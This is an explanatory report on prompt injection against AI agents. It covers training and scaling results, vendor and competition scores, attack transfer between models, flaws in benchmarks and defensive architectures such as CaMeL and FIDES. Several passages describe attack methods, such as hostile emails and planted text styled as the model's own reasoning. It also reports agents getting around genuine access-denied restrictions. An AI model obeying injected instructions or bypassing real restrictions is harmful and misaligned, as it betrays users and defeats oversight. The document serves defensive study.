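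Size also made little difference to resistance against static attacks. After training, the four models' ASRs on SEP are within 2.4 points of one another and don't consistently rise or fall with size or capability. Qwen3 4B's AgentDojo figure may be low partly because the model could not complete the attacker's tasks.

The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost little on general tests (its MMLU score went from 72.0% to 71.7%), and it can be compared with Llama 3.3 70B under an adaptive attack. The attacker can see the model's internals and uses them to search for text that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen word. Before training, the attack succeeded in 181 of 208 cases on the 8B model and 204 of 208 on the 70B. After training, it succeeded in 43 cases on the 8B model and 98 on the 70B, more than twice as many. The task is so simple that the larger model's greater competence is unlikely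 to explain the difference. These results don't support the idea that a more capable model learns to rank instructions more thoroughly, but they cover only one pair of models, from different releases and with different training settings, and few real attackers can see a commercial model's internals.

Commercial models can resist injection well in one setting and badly in another. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 2.3% of the time on AgentDojo and 74.6% of the time on SEP, where GPT-5 also did badly. Most of SEP's extra instructions do not contradict the user's request, so a model trained to resolve conflicts may still follow them. This is the same gap as in the formal definition. Chen and colleagues caution that these commercial services may include hidden defenses besides the model's training.

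### Size, training examples and computation

Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of model size and adversarial training, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Adversarial training means finding attacks that work on a model, training the model to answer correctly despite them, and repeating. The researchers attacked models of different sizes from several families on several classification tasks, in which a model assigns text to a category. They used more than one kind of attack and varied how much computation went into attacking and defending.

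Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust, which agrees with the mixed results for undefended agents. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. If a model ten times larger needed a third as many examples, for instance, it would still use more than three times the computation, because each example would take roughly ten times as much.

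Training the 8B Meta-SecAlign model took under half an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips, while training the 70B model took seven hours on eight newer H200s.

Attackers' success rate also rose smoothly as they used more computation, against both undefended and adversarially trained models. When Howe and colleagues combined the two trends, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did at every model size. They still suggest that larger, adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Both conclusions can be true if the attackers' lead shrinks as models grow, but the second is a projection beyond the models they tested.

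Some of these findings apply to agents more than others. A classifier, like the rankers described earlier, has no tools, so its competence at the attacker's task hardly affects the result. However, the test does not involve ranking a user above a web page, and an agent reads far more text over many steps.

The finding about attackers has the best support outside classification. Wallace and colleagues found that success rates rose clearly when an attacking model could query its target more times, and Guo and colleagues' automated attacker kept improving as it trained. The finding that larger models learn more from each example has less support. It implies that larger models should have become more resistant than smaller ones after Meta-SecAlign's training, but they did not. The training set of about 19,000 examples may have been large enough for every model to learn all it could from static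 attacks.

### OpenAI's scores for GPT-6

OpenAI now publishes two scores for resistance to the attacks that GPT-Red generates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, the direct score covers a user's attempts to override the system or developer message, and the indirect score covers injections. The indirect score is the average share of single queries on which the model resists the injection.

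GPT-6 Sol, the model that paying ChatGPT users received in October 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the system card that OpenAI published that month. The model failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks but about once in 35 indirect ones. One likely reason is that a direct attack arrives in a message that clearly ranks below the developer's, while an indirect attack is mixed in with material the agent needs for its work.

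More than 3% of attackers can succeed against a model that scores 97.13%, because an attacker can try more than once. On another benchmark, reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but 15 attempts produced at least one success 20.0% of the time.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, so a high score may partly reflect training against that one attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol was trained this way, yet its ASR on the benchmark with 15 attempts was 20.0%, barely below GPT-5.5's 20.8%. The gains of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model when it came out in September, did carry over to attacks from outside the company. On a set collected by the security firm Gray Swan, its ASR within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

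### Whether more capable models learn the hierarchy better

GPT-5.6 is a useful test because its three versions differ in capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Their scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, follow the same order. The indirect figures in the table are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

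| Model | Capability (HealthBench Professional) | ASR, OpenAI's indirect test | ASR within 15 attempts, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 3.77% | 20.0% |

The two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders. On OpenAI's test, the weakest model is slightly the most resistant, but all three are within a point of one another. On the other benchmark, the weakest model is more than twice as easy to attack as the strongest. This pattern would appear if all three models learned to resist GPT-Red about equally well and the more capable ones were better at applying what they learned to other attacks. It would also appear if OpenAI had put more safety work into its flagship, as Fisher suspected of Nvidia. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

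In the GPT-6 family, resistance to indirect attacks rises with capability, from 95.80% for Luna to 97.13% for Sol and 99.79% for Astra. But Astra's score comes from an earlier card than the other two, and the test may have changed since then. GPT-6 Luna's score is also lower than the 97.06% implied for GPT-5.6 Luna, even though OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Sol and Luna were both substantially more robust than their predecessors.

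Together with Meta-SecAlign, these results suggest that models of very different capability can learn to resist the kind of attack they train on. Any advantage for stronger models is more likely to appear against unfamiliar attacks, and the evidence on those comes mainly from one company's products.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it acts has a chance to check where an instruction came from. OpenAI says in the Astra card that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to bypass safety rules. Injections never diverted GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on WASP, but they still succeeded in about half of cases on SEP. This may be because reasoning helps most when the injected instruction clearly conflicts with the user's goal, as it does on WASP. On SEP, a careful model could conclude that it should answer both requests.

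Meta-SecAlign cannot answer this question because Chen and colleagues trained and tested their most capable model, Qwen3.6 27B, with its reasoning switched off. They expect reasoning models to need reinforcement learning instead, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning by imitating it. In one attack that Wallace and colleagues describe, GPT-Red wrote a search result in the style of the target model's reasoning. The target then referred to the planted text as if it were its own earlier thinking and carried out the attacker's command. Ye and colleagues measured this confusion, in which a message's style outweighs its label. Longer reasoning does not help if the model builds on a planted step.

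More capable models can also misapply the hierarchy. 鲍 reports OpenAI's observation that its models, as they become more capable, sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for an injection. In one OpenAI test, agents face genuine restrictions, such as access-denied errors, which reach the model through its tools and so have the lowest rank. An agent that mistakes such a restriction for an attack has a reason to ignore it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol got around the restrictions in 28% of runs, down from 34% for its predecessor, though OpenAI has not said how many of those cases began with this mistake.

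## How well today's leading models resist injection

The most resistant models now withstand more than 99% of single attempts in some tests, but no model in the largest public competition withstood every attack. Models are hard to compare fairly because a score depends on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had, and what software surrounded the model.

### The Gray Swan competition

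The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent had tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

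Each scenario begins partway through a conversation, which the participant can read. The participant knows which harmful action to aim for and writes text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check urgent emails, and the participant controls a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. A program checks the agent's actions, and in most scenarios a language model also grades whether the final reply conceals them.

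Real attackers rarely know this much about a conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. But the concealment rule lowers the measured success rate, because an attack that causes harm but leaves a clue in the reply counts as a failure.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates make the best model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

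Anthropic, whose model had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), proposed the competition and commented on its design. Participants saw only anonymous model names, assigned at random for each person, so they could not easily favor or avoid a particular developer. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and this number had no clear relationship with the ASR. But a small group of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a model's score could depend on which models they spent their time attacking.

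### Capability and resistance across 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' ASRs with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to have slightly lower ASRs. The p-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong would occur about 30% of the time if capability and ASR were unrelated.

With 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.55 to pass the usual test of significance. The standard 95% interval around the correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with more capable models being much harder to inject or somewhat easier. Even this interval is probably too narrow, since it treats the models as independent and the 13 come from only nine developers. Factors other than capability clearly matter too, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 8.5% and Kimi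 K2 only 4.8%, although their GPQA Diamond scores were nearly the same (about 85%).

Within the Claude family, the more capable models had lower rates, with 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. This is more suggestive than the overall correlation because models from one developer differ in fewer ways. But Anthropic may have trained the three differently against injection, perhaps giving the larger models more of that training. The test conditions also differed, with reasoning on for Haiku and off for the other two.

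The concealment rule accounts for part of the order as well. Dividing a model's ASR by the share of harmful actions it concealed gives a rough estimate of how often it carried out the harmful action at all. (It is rough because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks.)

| Model | ASR | Harmful actions that were also concealed | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
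| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

In the published figures, Haiku was 2.6 times as easy to attack as Opus, but its estimated rate of harmful actions was only about 1.5 times as high. Much of Opus's advantage came from replies that revealed the attack, which helps a user who reads the reply but doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

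Training against injections did not guarantee a low attack success rate. The competition included a 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model from Meta, which was trained to resist injections. It belonged to the group of open-weight models (those anyone can download), which Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust. If training explains the differences between models, the kind of training must matter, and a method that works well against fixed attacks may not work well against several hundred human attackers.

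### Attack transfer between models

Gray Swan then tested whether attacks that beat one model also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against the original 13 models and two more. Every model faced nearly the same attacks, so differences in attackers' effort affect the comparison much less.

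Attacks transferred mostly from more resistant models to more vulnerable ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 fell in between, succeeding 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model.

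Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat the best safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. This is supported by the success of a single template, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A simpler possible explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. An attack that beats the most resistant model would then usually beat the rest, while most attacks that beat a less resistant model would be too weak to beat more resistant ones. Attacks would therefore transfer mainly from more resistant models to less resistant ones, even if the models had no particular flaw in common.

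The exact percentages are uncertain. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%. Agents also vary from run to run, so some attacks failed when repeated on the same model they had succeeded against. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the measured transfer rates.

The one-way transfer of attacks matters when choosing a model. An attacker can practice cheaply on an open-weight model, but in this competition that practice was of little use against the most resistant models. Attacks developed against the strongest models, however, are likely to work on an organization's weaker one.

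Running the same attacks on every model also changed some rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to beat in the competition, but in the rerun its ASR was 45%, below Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 16%. It had an advantage because it was not in the competition, so none of the attacks came from successes against it. However, at most 369 of the attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of these had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR on the rest would be about 36%, still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

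### Newer models

The models in the competition are now more than a generation old. In July 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5, with results on a successor benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were selected because they worked on many models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases.

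Anthropic also ran tests in which the attackers improved their attacks through experience with models. The table compares four Claude models, all with reasoning on and no added safeguards. The last three columns give the attack success rate per attempt.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
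| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

The consistent order seen in the 2025 Claude family does not hold for these models. Mythos 5, which belongs to the line that Anthropic sells for its customers' hardest technical problems, was more resistant than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the browser, however, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 about 32 times as often as against Sonnet 5. Depending on which result they saw, a reader could conclude that capability protects a model or that it makes the model easier to inject.

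Reasoning has no consistent effect either. Turning on reasoning for Opus 4.8 cut the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. In Gray Swan's earlier rerun, the rate for Kimi K2 was slightly lower with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%).

Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8, but the coding test may exaggerate the improvement. Shade, the automated tool used as the attacker, trained against an earlier set of models, so its attacks on Opus 5 were tuned to older models. Anthropic's earlier system cards included a contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 was not yet ready.

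In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called that model its most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes a large gain in performance over Opus 5, so capability and resistance rose together, though the newer model also had newer training. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

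Scores that different companies publish are hard to compare. OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5's 2.0% are both for 15 attempts with Gray Swan attacks, but they don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI measured 27.0% and Anthropic 20.0%, which suggests that the attack sets or settings differ. Anthropic's own comparison is also uneven, because the company tested Claude models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. Such safeguards would favor the competitors, so they cannot explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks.

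### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

**P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance that a single attempt succeeds (p) is 0.002, and the number of attempts (k) is 15. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.998¹⁵, or about 0.970, so the formula predicts at least one success in about 3.0% of cases, compared with the 2.0% Anthropic measured.

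Rounding does not fully explain the gap. A published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the formula could predict from 2.2% to 3.7%, which is still above the measured value. The formula also overestimates in other tests. In the table, the figures for Opus 4.5 are from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are from the Opus 5 card.

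| Model and test | ASR, one attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67.5% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
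| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

In the last row, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and about 15 of them (0.54%) succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time, so the 0.54% average does not describe any of the scenarios.

The same thing happens whenever some cases are easier to attack than others. Extra attempts soon add little in the easy cases, where the attacker has probably already succeeded, and they rarely succeed in the hard ones. The overall success rate therefore rises more slowly than it would if every case had the average risk.

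A measured rate below the prediction thus means that the risk is concentrated in certain kinds of work, not that the model gets better at resisting as the attacker keeps trying. An agent that does only hard-to-attack work faces less risk, but an attacker who can find the vulnerable kind has a much better chance of success than average. For Opus 5, 15 attempts still raised the success rate tenfold, from 0.2% to 2.0%.

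The formula can also underestimate the risk of a successful attack. It assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, but a person who sees each result can improve the next attempt.

A model's resistance to injection can vary widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with reasoning switched on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A single score for a model hides this difference. VentureBeat credits Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 with separating results by setting in a way other cards do not.

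### Flaws in the benchmarks

INFUSE, an October 2026 benchmark of command-line agents, compares models' attack success rates with their MMLU-Pro scores, the number of steps they took on ordinary tasks, and the amount of reasoning text they produced. Only MMLU-Pro measures capability. The plots omit three of the 19 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best at the benchmark's ordinary tasks. They therefore provide little evidence about how capability relates to attack success among the strongest models in the study.

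Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues explain that a spending limit cut the model's runs short. The low figure is therefore not evidence of resistance. A separate program that looked for concrete traces of an attack, such as stolen files, found them in 11.4% of the runs.

The judge used for the main attack success rate was also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and decided whether the injection had influenced the agent. Its agreement with human reviewers was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models scored 0.92.

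Despite these flaws, the two measures are useful together because they roughly correspond to adopting the attacker's goal and completing it. The judge counts an attack as successful once the injection affects the agent's actions, while the program counts it only if the attacker's task is completed. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of ordinary tasks by the judge's count, and its attack success rate was 29.9% according to the judge and 16.2% according to the program. GPT-5 completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks, and its attack success rates were 26.3% and 25.8%. Injections influenced the two models about equally often, but GPT-5 almost always completed the attacker's task once influenced. The correspondence is imperfect, since the program counted more successful attacks on GPT-5.4 than the judge did.

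GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate first step and carried them out along with the requested work. A test that identifies hijacked agents by their failure to do the user's task would miss these cases.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple existing agent program. When they repeated successful attacks in two commercial programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task, only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. The new software does not account for the whole drop, because agents vary between runs and some attacks would have failed on a second try in Mini-SWE-Agent too. The developer's instructions can also change the score considerably. On a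 subset of especially effective attacks, an explicit warning against injected instructions lowered the average ASR of five models from 58.2% to 14.3%.

A test can also become too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting results on an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

### Where an injection appears

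An agent may obey an injected instruction in one place and ignore it in another. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by moving the same injected text among 36 places, such as web pages, calendar entries, code files and team messages. Their 30 long tasks gave the agent reason to visit many of these places. Most of their results count only runs in which the agent read the injection, so a model gets no credit for resisting one it never saw.

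On average, GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times as often when they appeared in a project's documentation as when they appeared in a code or data file. Guo, Liu and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their surroundings more than others. They inferred the effect from behavior and did not measure anything like trust inside the models. The pattern differs between models, so a benchmark that always puts its injections in the same kind of place could accidentally favor one model over another.

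Shorter coding tasks were easier to attack than longer ones. GPT-5.4 followed the injection in 23.8% of runs when it had one job to do and in 10.7% when it had four or five.

The table gives each model's overall ASR, in percent, with the same fixed text. "Workflow" covers office work across applications such as Slack and GitHub.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
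| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted injection very well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a recent model from a leading developer, still followed a plain, fixed injection most of the time. GPT-5-mini looked perfectly secure in tool-use tests but not in other tests.

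When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the injection without comment. In the tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected 33.2% of the injections that failed against it, while GPT-4o rejected 0.7%. GPT-4o tried and failed to carry out another 18.0%, which GPT-5.4 never did. GPT-5.4's low attack success rate in these tests therefore came from not adopting the attacker's goal, rather than from being unable to carry it out.

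Despite their near-zero rates, these models can still be vulnerable to injection. Guo, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write injections and choose where to put them, using GPT-4o as its only target. They then used it against GPT-5.4 without further training. Three standard attack texts never succeeded, even in the same places as the trained attacker's injections. The trained attacker succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, and GPT-5.4 completed its ordinary work as well as it did without an attack.

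## Why secure architectures ask more of the model

Architectural defenses can protect an agent even when its model fails to resist an injection, but they also change the model's job. The model may have to choose actions without reading the emails they depend on, or write a program to handle results that don't exist yet. A more capable model can recover some of the usefulness lost to these restrictions, but no model can recover all of it, because the defenses forbid actions that some legitimate tasks require.

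### An ordinary agent and a split design

An office task from Costa and colleagues shows how the designs differ. The user asks an agent to read the top three emails in the inbox and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. Suppose one contains a request for a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3 p.m.

An ordinary agent needs two tool calls, one to read the emails and one to create the event. By the time the model writes the second call, it has read all three emails, including any injection. To compare designs, Costa and colleagues count a tool call as safe only if the model wrote it from trusted inputs. The call to create the event breaks this rule even when no email contains an injection, because emails are untrusted. Software that enforced the rule on an ordinary agent would block the legitimate event as well as the attack.

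In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a split design, which divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. When an email tool returns results, the software stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". The second model, which is quarantined, can read the text but has no tools.

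This works well when the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. To summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model requests the emails as a variable, has the quarantined model summarize it, and passes the resulting variable to the messaging tool. An injection could still corrupt the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model leave it empty, but it could not add another tool call.

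This design fails on the meeting task because the next step depends on what the emails say. The planning model can ask the quarantined model to look for a meeting request, but the answer goes into another variable that the planning model cannot read, so it cannot tell whether to create an event or stop. A more capable planning model would have the same problem. The developer could add a tool for reading variables, but reading the emails would expose the planning model to whatever an attacker had written in them.

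### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, solves this by having the planning model write the decision into a program before anyone has read the emails. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. Where the plan needs information from outside text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function and gets back values in a fixed format. A simplified plan for the meeting task could look like this:

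```
emails = read_emails(3)
meeting = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find any meeting request", emails,
    format = [found, date, time, participants])
if meeting.found:
    create_event(meeting.date, meeting.time, meeting.participants)
```

The planning model never receives any of the emails' content. An attacker's email could make the quarantined model return a meeting that nobody requested or the wrong participants, but it could not add a line of code that forwards the inbox to a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data can select among the program's existing paths but cannot create new ones.

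Wrong values can still do harm, so CaMeL has a second layer of protection. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function that the developer supplies) checks the call, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call. In the meeting task, this happens just before the program creates the event. A policy that accepted participants only from trusted sources would keep an attacker off the invitation, but it would also block the legitimate meeting, since Alice's and Charlie's names come from an email too.

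Developers can draw this line in different places. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient of an email may come from untrusted text, but the subject and body may not, which keeps attackers from writing the message. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but letting the message depend on a web search, which keeps attackers from choosing where the message goes. Each policy would block some tasks that the other allows.

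CaMeL's tracking also has gaps, including two that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified and Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. First, the interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a meeting. If no email does, the "no" keeps its trusted label, even though it now depends on the emails. Second, CaMeL can have the planning model try again when a program fails, and repeated failures caused by policies can leak information about the hidden data. *ToolFence* (2026) lists these retries among the reasons CaMeL runs slowly, along with writing the program and the additional calls to the quarantined model. A model that writes faulty programs would therefore slow CaMeL down and create more chances for information to leak.

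### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent's step-by-step loop and adds information-flow control. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Text drawn from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted if either document is untrusted.

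The software hides a result from the planning model only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planning model might therefore see when an email arrived but find a variable name in place of its text. For the meeting task, it makes five calls:

1. Read the three emails, whose untrusted text goes into variables.
2. Have the quarantined model check for a meeting request, with the answer limited to true or false.
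3. Open that answer.
4. If it is true, have the quarantined model extract the details of the event into a new variable.
5. Create the event by passing that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker can influence the true-or-false answer but cannot fit an instruction into it. The answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among four actions would carry at most two, while free text has no such limit. A policy engine checks the labels before each tool call. If its rule is that a call must depend only on trusted inputs, it would still block the last step, because opening the answer brought untrusted data into the conversation. The developer therefore has to adopt a looser rule that accepts a true-or-false value.

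Costa and colleagues left these limited answers out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them. In that version, the planning model could open a variable at any time, but doing so made the whole conversation untrusted, and the policies then blocked many of the tools.

### Progent, DRIFT and ROPE

Three other defenses let the agent choose its actions one at a time and check each one. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules that allow or deny particular tool calls, and it can update the rules as results arrive. DRIFT predicts the sequence of calls the task should need and has a language model judge any departure from it. Some requests leave the choice of action to outside content, as when a user tells the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. In their AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues found that Progent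 and DRIFT often permit only tools that read information when given such requests. This blocks most of the attacks on these requests, but it also keeps the agent from doing most of what the user asked.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the origin of important details instead of predicting the agent's actions. A language model reads the request and some trusted facts about the user's account, then decides which sources may supply each sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment. The strictest setting accepts only values from the request. Others also accept values from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or from protected records such as the user's past orders. While the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of text came from. A sensitive value passes only if it appears, complete and unchanged, in text from an accepted source. Rewording an injection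 cannot change the decision about a given value, because no language model takes part in this check.

In one test of DRIFT and ROPE, a user asked an agent to download a document that Lily had sent as a link, summarize it and email the summary back to her. DRIFT had guessed Lily's address from the request alone. When the agent tried to use the real address from Lily's email, DRIFT blocked it because it didn't match the guess, and the summary went to the guessed address. ROPE accepted the real address because the user had named Lily and the email platform had verified the sender.

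ROPE moves some of the difficult work to the model that sets the rules. Ma, Xiao and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to revise their plans. The agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks when Claude Opus 4.8 set the rules, and between 20.0% and 23.3% when three cheaper models did.

### The skills these designs require

Planning before seeing any results is the hardest of the new skills. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it caused most of the failed tasks when they tested CaMeL with several agents working together. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. A good planner can prepare for some surprises. In one task about a chiller's sensors, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program with a second way to look up the relevant sensors if the first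 returned an error. The program also checked that its final answer named specific sensors. But no planner can foresee every instruction a document might contain. In tests by Ma, Xiao and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of the 60 AgentDyn tasks with any of four models.

The planning model must also write code for output it has never seen. An ordinary agent can read a list of emails to find the sender's name, but CaMeL's planning model has to name the right field in advance, and the program fails if it guesses wrong. Poor tool documentation can therefore make a capable model look like a bad planner. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions do not specify what each tool returns, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to all of them, which they regard as a modest, one-time job. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that developers have to specify both CaMeL and Progent in full for a given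 set of tools before using them.

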